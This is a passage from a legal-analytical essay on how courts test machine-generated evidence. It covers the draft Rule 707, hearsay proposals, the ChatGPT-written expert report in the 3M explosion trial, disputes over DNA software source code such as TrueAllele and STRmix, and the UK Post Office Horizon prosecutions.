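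In her reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination*, Roth agrees that courtroom questioning is a poor test of a process and welcomes most of the reforms, but she rejects dividing evidence into the products of persons and the products of processes. A DNA report depends on machines, on a laboratory's rules for which signals to ignore, and on an analyst's decision about when to override those rules. The certificate in *Melendez-Diaz* also contained a person's assurance that the machine was clean and calibrated. If cross-examination can't test that assurance, she says, courts should find something that can, such as maintenance and contamination logs.

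She also thinks Cheng and Nunn are too lenient with human witnesses. They accept that one could measure the error rate of a perfume tester who tells fragrances apart, but they would still leave such subjective judgments to ordinary cross-examination. The jury would surely learn more from the error rate. Similarly, a defendant whom an eyewitness has picked from a set of photographs needs to know how the police arranged and presented them.

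I think Roth has the better of the argument about categories, and AI systems make her point stronger.

A chatbot's answer depends on how the developer trained the model, what material the user supplies and how the user words the question. A measured error rate accounts for only some of these factors, and someone still has to explain the rest.

### A federal rule for AI evidence

The Advisory Committee has been considering what to do about AI since 2023. Rule 702 already applies when an expert witness relies on an AI system. The committee worried about parties who offer the output by itself, or through someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and does not know how it works.

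Its solution was a new Rule 707, released for public comment in August 2025. The rule would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* sets out the main argument in favour, that AI output often works like expert testimony and parties should not be able to use it to avoid the safeguards for experts. Critics raised several objections:

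- Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" covered too much.
- The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.
- Some thought it was too early for a rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.
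- One speaker, whose statement is in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), wanted standards written for machines, since Rule 702 uses the vocabulary of human experts. The drawback is that AI evidence would then face different standards depending on whether an expert testified.

Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert to vouch for it. The committee's May 2026 redraft ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The redraft applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines, and requires the proponent to give the other side reasonable notice.

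A note that accompanies the draft tells judges what to consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for example through a research licence
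- whether the opponent has enough information about how and why it works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose

This is a good list for anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI system's claim, in court or elsewhere. But it mostly concerns access, which is useful only to someone who can exploit it. The defence lawyers in Garrett and Neufeld's transcripts were free to challenge the forensic analysts but seldom had an expert of their own, so a research licence would not have helped them much.

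The note also advises that when nobody can explain a system, the judge should in most cases find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent can overcome this if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and validation studies show a low error rate. Since nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches a particular answer, this exception would probably matter more than the rule. Admissibility would then depend heavily on whether the validation studies resembled the case.

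### Evidence that nobody can cross-examine

Even if the redraft became law, the proponent could use an expert to satisfy the judge before trial and then present the output to the jury without calling the expert. The committee acknowledges in its note that a jury can watch a human expert under cross-examination, but that it "may be more difficult to attack the weight of AI output".

The note suggests some substitutes for cross-examination. The opponent can call an expert, introduce data that undermine the output, or show that the system has produced contradictory outputs. The judge can warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. These resemble Roth's proposals, and they might work better than cross-examination does on an honest but mistaken witness. They also take more work, because the opponent has to find the contrary evidence instead of drawing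 it out of the other side's expert.

A lawyer can type questions into a chatbot and get answers, so in that sense the committee is wrong that AI cannot be cross-examined. But the answers are useful only if they reveal something about how the system produced its original claim, and a fluent explanation may not do so.

The committee decided to have technical experts look at the redraft before seeking another round of public comments. It scheduled a symposium for October 15, 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged the committee to discuss whether anyone could meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

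The symposium also covered a draft rule on deepfakes. Rule 707 would require the proponent to show from the start that the AI output was reliable, but the deepfake draft would first require the opponent to produce evidence of fabrication. Only then would the proponent have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee didn't want parties to demand an inquiry into every video just by calling it fake. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge.

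Neither rule looks likely to take effect soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Defining AI is difficult. The redraft's definition, borrowed from a 2020 statute, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which could include a lot of ordinary software.

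### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed a simpler way to close the gap, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems. Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, gives the abstract of Bellin's forthcoming article. Bellin thinks the existing rules mostly work for AI, because experts already have to show that their tools are reliable. But no rule squarely prevents a non-expert witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. If the officer said that a neighbour had concluded this, it would be hearsay.

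Treating AI statements as hearsay would not exclude all of them, since the hearsay rule has many exceptions, and Bellin argues that these are surprisingly good at separating the AI evidence courts should admit from the rest. His proposal also has a practical advantage over Rule 707, because judges and lawyers apply the hearsay rule all the time and it would exclude an officer's remark about ChatGPT by default, without a hearing on how language models work.

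Roth considered a rule of this kind in 2017 and rejected it. The hearsay rule relies on the oath, physical presence and cross-examination, none of which suits a machine. Many of its exceptions come from tradition, and little evidence supports them even for people. Courts also turned to machines partly because human witnesses are fallible, so it would be strange to exclude machine evidence as broadly as human hearsay.

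Excluding a machine's statement as hearsay would also leave a party with fewer options than excluding a person's. When a judge excludes a neighbour's statement, the party that wanted it can often call the neighbour to testify, but it cannot call ChatGPT. The party would have to find an exception or hire an expert who could defend the system's conclusion under Rule 702, which is roughly where the redraft of Rule 707 would have led. Bellin's approach seems best suited to casual uses of a chatbot, where the output has little value as evidence anyway. For a carefully validated system, a judge would still need some way to assess the validation, and the hearsay exceptions were not designed for that.

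### The expert who asked ChatGPT

A 2026 trial in Texas showed what an opponent can do when a person vouches for an AI system's output. In January 2020, an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people. Victims sued 3M, alleging that it had failed to properly maintain the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired an engineer as an expert witness and paid him $90,000 for a 30-page report.

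Before the trial, the victims' lawyers noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that the engineer's deposition, at which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, then stopped for three hours while he collected 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. He had uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reports that the engineer had also asked for an "exceptional" report showing that 3M bore no fault for the explosion.

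3M tried to disqualify its own expert, and the victims' lawyers called him to the stand. He admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report but stood by his qualifications, according to Irish Legal News' *US*. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M plans to appeal. The jurors also heard other evidence, so we can't tell how much the logs affected the verdict.

The lawyers could use the logs to impeach the engineer in two standard ways. His request to show that 3M was not at fault revealed bias, and his question about the pictures cast doubt on his expertise. The lawyers needed a witness who had to answer under oath and a record of what he had typed, but they did not need to question ChatGPT or understand how it works.

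Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) recounts a 2024 New York case in which an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his estimate of what a trustee owed for delaying the sale of a property in the Bahamas. The expert could not remember his prompts or explain what sources the chatbot had used. The court held that lawyers must disclose the use of AI in expert evidence, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing before anyone relies on it.

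A human sponsor is most useful when the fault lies in how someone used the system, as it did in Texas. Suppose the engineer had asked a neutral question and ChatGPT had made a subtle mistake about how the gas spread. He might have repeated it in good faith, and hours of cross-examination might have shown only that he trusted the answer. The opponent would need to test the system or redo the analysis to find the mistake. Roth warns that experts who recite a machine's conclusions can create a "veneer of scrutiny" while no one examines the machine.

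## Does a challenger need to see inside the system?

An opponent can examine a machine by running it on test cases or by reading its code. US courts disagree about whether a defendant who can run tests also needs to read the code. Two of the fullest opinions concern the same DNA program, TrueAllele, whose source code New York's highest court kept closed in *Wakefield*. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court held that a murder defendant was entitled to study the code. In 2026, a federal appeals court held that another defendant didn't need it because he could run tests.

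### How the software analyses a DNA mixture

Forensic laboratories look at a standard set of places on the chromosomes, called loci. At each locus a person has two alleles, one from each parent, and their lengths vary from person to person. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, measures the lengths and plots them as peaks on a chart. If only one person left the DNA, each locus should have at most two peaks, and an analyst can often compare the chart with a suspect's by hand.

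A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people. Three peaks at a locus could come from two people or from three, and the copying process adds small false peaks beside the real ones. When there is very little DNA, some alleles don't show up, and contamination can add stray ones.

Probabilistic genotyping software tries out many combinations of genotypes and calculates how well each would explain the peaks. It then combines the results into a likelihood ratio:

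LR = P(peaks, if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(peaks, if someone else did)

The ratio points towards the suspect if it is above 1 and away from him if it is below 1. *When algorithms testify* explains that the process isn't fully automatic. An analyst decides how many people contributed, and with most programs the laboratory also sets a threshold and discards any peak below it.

Upturn, a nonprofit that filed a brief in the New Jersey case, pointed out that such a program can fail in its underlying science, in the developer's statistical models or in the code. The first two are design errors, while a coding error keeps the program from doing what its designers intended. An analyst can also misuse a program that has neither kind of error, for example by giving it the wrong number of contributors.

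### Code under a protective order

In April 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Officers arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. A conventional DNA comparison linked him to the mask, but the sample from the revolver was too poor for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company that owns TrueAllele, and its analysis linked him to the revolver too.

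Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, testified for two days at a *Frye* hearing. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. The trial judge refused. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant may study the code of a novel DNA program, along with records of its design, testing and bugs, if he shows a particular need. A protective order would limit who could see the material and what they could do with it. To decide whether a defendant has shown the need, a judge should consider:

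- whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert
- how specific it is
- how the court can protect the company's trade secrets
- anything else particular to the case

The judges thought Pickett's lawyers could not meaningfully cross-examine Perlin without this access. The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. None of the studies checked whether the code correctly carried out the method. Upturn added that the version Cybergenetics had used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study the prosecution cited. Many other courts had accepted TrueAllele, but the Appellate Division called their decisions a "house of cards." Those courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and the same studies.

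A tester can't check a single likelihood ratio, because it has no known right answer, but can check thousands of them together without seeing the code. The judges were therefore only partly right to regard studying the code as the closest substitute for checking a ratio. If the program works, a ratio of about 1,000 should turn up 1,000 times as often for people who contributed to a sample as for people who didn't. If it turns up only 50 times as often, the program overstates the evidence.

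### Tests instead of code

Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID. The state laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on it. Cybergenetics ran the data through TrueAllele and got a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson challenged this at a reliability hearing and lost, then pleaded guilty to illegal possession while keeping the right to appeal. The Third Circuit ruled against him in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Bove. Before the hearing ended, the defence had received:

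- the algorithm that guides TrueAllele's calculations
- the chance to use a computer running TrueAllele, with the profiles from the gun and from Anderson and about 27,000 others from a university laboratory
- records of how the company had tested the two main parts of the software, one of which separates a mixture into individual profiles while the other calculates the ratio
- a log of changes to the source code, including bug fixes
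- TrueAllele's calculations in the case, and the results from five unaffiliated programs that Cybergenetics had run on the same profiles, all of which gave similar ratios

The prosecution also identified 42 validation studies. But the defence did not get the source code, and Bove gave several reasons why it didn't need it. Under *Daubert*, a court considers whether a method can be tested, and the defence could have tried to show that TrueAllele gave wrong answers. The code only implements an algorithm that the defence already had. Any unfairness in withholding the code was a matter for the rules that require prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the defence, not for a reliability hearing. Forensic DNA specialists generally accept the method. Roth had recommended requiring the agreement of software engineers as well, and the New Jersey judges thought their agreement relevant, but the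 court declined to require it.

The court also noted that the defence had found no error in the program. One defence expert testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines, or about 1,000 in TrueAllele's 170,000, but nobody connected this average to a fault in the program. Another judge had already let one of Anderson's experts review TrueAllele's code in a separate case, and he identified no specific problem. This counts in the program's favour, but less than it seems to, because he had wanted more access than he got and may have been unable to discuss any problems he found. He had worked under a protective order, which Anderson's lawyers never asked the judge to relax.

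Perlin supplied the error rates that the court accepted. He said TrueAllele wrongly pointed to a non-contributor 0.005% of the time, or once in 20,000 comparisons, while human analysts made such errors 2 to 6% of the time. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, he estimated one error in about 146 trillion.

The first figure came from running the program. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) used 92 samples from 72 criminal cases. But nobody can have run the program 146 trillion times, so the second figure must come from a calculation. The simplest such calculation assumes that the program's ratios are correct. It multiplies the ratio for each result the laboratory might get by the probability of that result if the suspect did not contribute. Each product is the probability of the same result if he did contribute, so the products can't add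 up to more than 1. Their sum is the average ratio for non-contributors, so no more than one in 11.5 trillion non-contributors can get a ratio of 11.5 trillion or higher. The mathematics is sound, but it depends on the ratios being correct, which Anderson disputed. A coding error that inflated the ratio would also lower the calculated error rate.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, partly because New Jersey's disclosure rules favour defendants more than the federal ones do, and partly because the Third Circuit had only to decide whether the trial judge had acted within his discretion. The courts also applied different tests for expert evidence, although this difference may be fading. In a later New Jersey case about another DNA program, the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office defended the program under *Daubert* and a 2023 state decision. But the judges did disagree on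 the main question. Those in Pennsylvania thought tests were a good enough way to find out whether the code did what its author said, while those in New Jersey thought tests could not show this.

### What code reviews have found

The New Jersey judges supported their view with examples, including *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). In that case, the state's Supreme Court let experts for 20 people accused of drunk driving examine the code of a breath-testing machine, the Alcotest.

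The Alcotest measures each breath sample twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell. If the results from two samples are too far apart, it takes a third. That makes six readings, but the programmer had left room for only four, so the program could overwrite one. If the lost reading was the lowest, the machine could report too high a blood alcohol level. An ordinary test with a solution of known strength would miss this fault because it appeared only with a third sample, which perhaps 5% of people would normally have to give. The printouts listed all six readings correctly, so the court ordered prosecutors to recalculate every result that involved three samples.

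Code review by opponents deserves only part of the credit for this. The Appellate Division credited "outside objective analysis," but according to Justice Hoens, who wrote the *Chun* opinion, the expert who identified the fault worked for the manufacturer. The code also contained a formula that raised the fuel cell's reading to compensate for the cell's ageing. Both independent evaluators missed it, and the court learned of it from the manufacturer's programmer. The court considered the formula sound, though it contradicted the company's claim that the machine made two independent measurements. A defence expert reported thousands of programming errors, which the court dismissed as matters of style or theory. The order to open the code did expose a real error, but partly because it put people who already knew the code on the witness stand.

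The Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program developed by New York City's medical examiner, supports the New Jersey judges' position better. A federal judge ordered the city to disclose the code in 2016, and Nathaniel Adams, the engineer who later advised Pickett's lawyers, examined it. He found that the program dropped some loci from the calculation, without notice to the analyst, when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. Neither the published descriptions nor the validation records mentioned this rule. According to experts who filed a brief in *Pickett*, it tended to overstate the evidence of guilt. The city had used the program in thousands of prosecutions before replacing it. Someone may have added the rule after the validation study, in which case the study could not have caught it.

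The third example is STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. The Appellate Division wrote that analysts discovered coding errors after a court forced STRmix to reveal its code, and that independent reviewers found false results in 60 Australian cases. Two weeks later, STRmix (2021) objected that code review had uncovered none of the 14 coding faults found since the program's release. Users or its own team noticed three when the program gave odd results. They found the other eleven by calculating intermediate values separately and comparing them with the program's. Outsiders had inspected the code three times and missed faults already in it.

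STRmix also disputed the account of the Australian cases. It said that laboratory analysts had found the fault and reissued 24 witness statements before the cases went to court, and that the changes were minor. The company has an interest in saying so, but the Appellate Division also conceded that testing had first revealed the STRmix errors. This undermines the court's use of STRmix as an example of what code review can find, though not its point that validated DNA software can still have bugs.

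Reviews also take time. Perlin estimated that a person who read ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. The arithmetic is correct for one person working 2,000 hours a year, but defence lawyers dispute the estimate, and Adams planned to run the code, test it and discuss it with experts in other fields rather than read it line by line. The company had offered him a supervised visit at which he could take only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. The judges reasoned from Perlin's own figure that if the code takes eight years to read, a visit with pen and paper is not a serious review.

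The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* reports that defence teams in *Pickett* and a federal case later won an electronic copy that they could run. AI tools could now also do much of the first reading, if a protective order allowed their use.

### Asking a second program

An opponent who can't see the code can run a different program on the same data. This happened in a federal drug possession case in California that involved DNA from a plastic bag. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, compared the results. Both programs favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA to the sample, STRmix by a ratio of 24 and TrueAllele by between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

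To see how much this matters, suppose the other evidence makes it 10 to 1 that his DNA was on the bag, a probability of 91%. To account for the DNA evidence, we would normally multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, but the ratios here are stated as evidence against his DNA being there, so we divide. Dividing by STRmix's ratio of 24 gives odds of about 0.42 to 1, and dividing by TrueAllele's lower figure of 1.2 million gives 1 to 120,000. The table adds two results that STRmix's developers got by rerunning the program with other settings.

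| Program and settings | Ratio against contribution | Odds that he contributed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, as reported | 24 | 10 to 24 | 29% |
| TrueAllele, lower figure | 1.2 million | 1 to 120,000 | 0.0008% |
| TrueAllele, higher figure | 16.7 million | 1 to 1.67 million | 0.00006% |
| STRmix, lower threshold | 125,000 | 1 to 12,500 | 0.008% |
| STRmix, lowest threshold and a third contributor | 4 | 10 to 4 | 71% |

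A juror who started from these odds could reasonably still suspect the man after the first result, but not after the second. The figure of 24 also seems to have been the one in STRmix's range most favourable to him. STRmix's developers put the ratio in the case at 0.11, or about 1 in 9, which would leave a probability of 52%.

Thompson traced the gap to differences in the programs' models, settings and thresholds, and to an ad hoc procedure that he said TrueAllele used at some loci. Perlin, Butt and Wilson's (2024) *Commentary on* Thompson's report rejected this and attributed the gap to the threshold alone. The laboratory had set STRmix to ignore peaks below 40 units, which left 24 peaks at 14 loci. TrueAllele has no such threshold and used 210 peaks at 21 loci. When Perlin and his colleagues reran STRmix with a threshold of 10, its ratio rose to 4.8 million, within the range TrueAllele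 had given.

They concluded that more data had yielded more information. Their results broadly support this, but not at every step. With a threshold of 20, STRmix had 38 peaks to work with and produced a ratio of 30.5 million, but with a threshold of 10 it had 54 peaks and produced a lower ratio. Some of the extra peaks must have supported the opposite conclusion or been noise.

STRmix's developers and their colleagues replied to Thompson in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). They agreed that different inputs explained much of the gap, but denied that the rerun showed which answer was right. Laboratories set a threshold in advance to keep out false peaks, and an analyst who tries several thresholds can pick the most convenient result. The reply compared the two programs to weather forecasters who disagree. You can't learn anything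 about tomorrow's weather from their disagreement until you know how often each forecaster has been right.

This is a good reason for an analyst not to choose a threshold after seeing the results, but a weaker reason to stop an opponent from trying several. The opponent doesn't have to produce the official figure and only wants to know whether it depends on a choice that someone could reasonably have made differently. Here the figure did depend on such a choice, and the court would have learned little about that from the number 24. Thompson and his critics both recognise that finding the best threshold requires samples that come from known people and resemble the evidence.

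Programs can also disagree about whether the evidence supports a match. In a New York case, STRmix produced a ratio of about 300,000 linking a suspect to scrapings from a victim's fingernails. According to an email from Perlin that STRmix's developers quote, TrueAllele gave no statistical support for a match. Such comparisons need care, though. A brief in *Pickett* contrasted a TrueAllele ratio of 189 billion with a rival's 13,000, but STRmix's developers pointed out that the rival was an older manual method that ignores much of the data.

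Agreement between programs is also evidence against a coding error. The review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that STRmix and the open-source EuroForMix generally give ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other. In Anderson's case, six programs gave similar ratios. Separate teams are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, so this is strong evidence that a bug in TrueAllele did not produce the 11.5 trillion. All six ratios could still be wrong if the programs started from the same mistaken assumption about the number of contributors, or if the laboratory had contaminated the swab.

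### What each kind of access can detect

| Access | Design errors | Coding errors | Misuse in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the program on samples from known people | Well, if the samples resemble the evidence | Only those that the samples happen to trigger | No |
| Running a second program | Where the designs differ | Well, if the programs are independent | Only if the tester also questions the inputs |
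| Recalculating intermediate values | Poorly | Very well | Sometimes |
| Studying and running the code | Undocumented choices | Sometimes, though reviewers miss many | No |
| Records of the case, including raw data, settings and discarded runs | No | Sometimes | Very well |

Recalculating intermediate values has the best record of finding bugs in STRmix, though neither court gave it much attention. It requires a precise description of the method and access to the program's intermediate values, but not necessarily the code. Anderson's lawyers had the algorithm and a computer running the program, so they may have been able to do some of these checks.

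A defendant with limited money should therefore usually begin with the case records and with tests on samples like the one in dispute. The source code matters more when the documents are incomplete, when the program has changed since its validation or when only its developer has tested it. All three were arguably true in *Pickett*. A published method is not enough, because the code may differ from it. The New York program's code contained a rule that the published method did not.

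Allowing access also risks little. New Jersey's attorney general conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution, and defence experts can already see STRmix's code under a nondisclosure agreement. The Third Circuit may have been right that Anderson's lawyers had enough to test the program, but it identified little harm that a well-drafted protective order would not have prevented.

### When the system is a neural network

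The Appellate Division quoted the legal scholar Natalie Ram on two ways of testing software. In black-box testing, the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. In white-box testing, the tester can also see the code and use it to decide where to look for bugs. Ram reports that computer scientists regard black-box testing as the least powerful method available.

This assumes that the code contains the program's logic. In TrueAllele it does, because Perlin and his colleagues wrote down each step. A language model is a neural network, and its code mostly describes a long series of multiplications and additions. The same code could run a reliable model or an unreliable one, depending on the weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. If a court ordered an AI company to hand over only the source code, the opponent would learn very little about why the model gave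 a particular answer.

White-box access to a neural network therefore has to include the weights. With these, a tester can calculate which changes to a question would alter the answer most. The tester can also record the network's internal activity to look for signs that it handles two similar cases differently, or train a copy a little further to see whether it has behaviors that ordinary questions don't bring out. These methods can reveal more than a chat window, but none of them gives the tester a readable list of the steps the network followed. An expert who finds a suspicious pattern in the weights may struggle to show a judge that it caused the disputed answer.

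Some methods that work for DNA software also work much less well for language models. Adams could find the rule in New York's program because it was written in the code. A language model could learn a similar rule for ignoring certain evidence, and no line of code would reveal it. STRmix's developers could recalculate intermediate values because they knew what each value should be, but nobody has such a specification for the inside of a language model. Checking an answer with a second model is easy, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so two models may share a mistake more often than two DNA programs would share a bug.

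Recalculation still works for what an AI agent does outside the network. An agent that analyses data leaves scripts, files and results, so an opponent can rerun the scripts and compare the numbers. Researchers caught the figure of 0.9992 using only the agent's files.

Other information about the system can also be more useful than the weights. The training data may show that the model has seen few cases like the one in dispute. The developer's standing instructions to the model may explain why it favours a certain kind of answer. The user's prompts can reveal misuse, as the ChatGPT logs did in the Texas explosion trial. Outside evaluators of AI companies have to negotiate for much of this information, as Pickett's lawyers did for TrueAllele's code.

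Testing a system by its inputs and outputs matters more when nobody can read its logic. Pickett's lawyers complained that TrueAllele could give very different ratios for the same sample on successive runs. Language models also vary between runs, and a small change in wording can change the answer. A tester would need to repeat the original question many times, vary the details that shouldn't matter, and include cases with known answers. The tests have to use the version that produced the disputed claim, with the same instructions and tools, so the developer has to keep that version after releasing a new one. Anderson's lawyers had a computer running the program and 27,000 profiles to try on it, but someone who disputes a chatbot's answer will often have only the current version and whatever the user saved of the conversation.

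## What happens when the people affected cannot test the machine's claim?

Hunter Anderson's lawyers could at least run TrueAllele themselves, but the people the British Post Office prosecuted over missing money had almost nothing to test. Between 2000 and 2015, the Post Office used figures from an accounting system called Horizon to convict more than 700 subpostmasters, the people who run its local branches. Faults in Horizon, which the Japanese technology company Fujitsu ran for the Post Office, could make it look as if money had gone missing. Both organisations knew about some of these faults and did not tell the defendants.

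### How a shortfall became a crime

Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of an accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count came to less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference. Some paid out of their savings. Others could not pay, and signed accounts that falsely showed a balance so that they could keep the branch open. The Post Office could then charge them with false accounting, which was much easier to prove than theft.

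In most of these prosecutions, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. It also had the contract with the company that kept the records of Horizon's faults.

A shortfall of £75,000 means only that the cash and stock came to £75,000 less than the Horizon software calculated. Someone may have stolen the money, or a clerk may have typed an extra zero. Horizon may also have miscalculated, in which case the missing money may never have existed.

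### The rule that required proof

Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer document in an English criminal court had to show two things under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

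In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It fairly objected that the section required proof for every computer document but did nothing about figures typed in wrongly. The Post Office also argued for repeal, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't.

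The barrister Paul Marshall has called this a "colossal" error by the Law Commission. He says the Commission wrongly believed that most computer errors are apparent to the operator and that most come from what the operator enters. Some of Horizon's bugs gave the user no sign that anything was wrong, so a subpostmaster could be using a faulty system without knowing of any fault to tell the court about.

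An opponent can rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that they are unlikely to have the evidence to do so without access to the system. In a Lords debate in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), Baroness Chakrabarti said that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases. The burden formally stays with prosecutors, who must still prove theft beyond reasonable doubt. But if the software's figure is the only evidence that any money is missing, presuming it correct supplies most of the proof they need.

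Even so, critics may blame the repeal of section 69 too much. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew the shop's tills could satisfy the section by saying that they worked. A Post Office manager could probably have said the same of Horizon. The Post Office also won convictions while section 69 was still in force. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), Lord Beamish described a postmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998 and who waited nearly 30 years for the letter overturning her conviction.

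### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra ran the post office in West Byfleet, a village in Surrey. In January 2008, auditors found a shortfall of about £75,000. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and her trial began at Guildford Crown Court on 11 October 2010.

Her defence blamed Horizon and, unlike most defendants, she was able to get an expert to support it. Charles McLachlan, a professor with no previous experience of the system, gave evidence for her. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who knew it very well, gave evidence for the prosecution. This appeared to be a proper contest between opposing experts.

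McLachlan's report lists the checks that the Post Office gave him no opportunity to make. He could not test Horizon under controlled conditions or watch it on video in a working branch. He could not examine the logs of defects, the requests for changes or the list of outstanding known issues. Even the diagrams of Horizon's architecture in his report came from Jenkins. He could suggest ways the software might have failed, but he could not find out whether it had, and Jenkins could answer each suggestion from his own knowledge of the system.

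Warwick Tatford, the prosecuting barrister, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that he had made sure the defence knew about one fault, the Callendar Square bug, and had asked for any others to be disclosed. He also said he had told Jenkins clearly to be frank with McLachlan about Horizon's problems. Jenkins later told the Inquiry that nobody had properly explained to him the duties of an expert witness.

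In September 2010, Jenkins wrote a memo about another bug, which could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when they contained a loss or gain. The memo reached the Post Office's criminal lawyers on 8 October, the Friday before the trial, but the defence never received it. Notes from a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff list the risks if the bug became widely known, including "a loss of confidence in the Horizon System" and an effect on legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data.

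This bug affected a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so it did not cause her shortfall. But the prosecution told the jury that she would have noticed a software fault, and the memo described one that a user would not notice. The prosecution's argument also repeated one of the beliefs that Marshall criticises in the Law Commission's report.

The Independent reports that the Post Office lawyer Jarnail Singh had already asked Jenkins in March 2010 to find the "shortest span" of transaction logs that would "disprove or rebut" McLachlan's conclusions. Tatford called Singh's advice "disastrous". An engineer asked to rebut a criticism will search the logs differently from one asked to check whether it is right.

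Misra's lawyers asked the court to stop the case because of the missing disclosure, and the judge refused. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. She was pregnant at the time. Her challenge had failed for lack of records, but Singh afterwards wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

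Tatford later described the disclosure exercise as one "that failed". In his oral evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023), he wondered whether he should have insisted on an independent expert for the prosecution. That might have helped, since Jenkins worked for the company whose product was in dispute, but without the fault logs an independent expert would have been in much the same position as McLachlan. Section 69 might not have changed the result either, because Jenkins's evidence that Horizon worked would probably have satisfied it. The defence most needed the list of known faults, which already existed and which the Post Office could have asked Fujitsu to hand over.

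### The same software, with the records open

Subpostmasters who fought in the civil courts had an even harder time. In 2007, the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, who represented himself because he could not afford a lawyer, to repay a shortfall of about £26,000. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, more than twelve times the sum in dispute. The outcome would have deterred most people who heard about it from doing the same.

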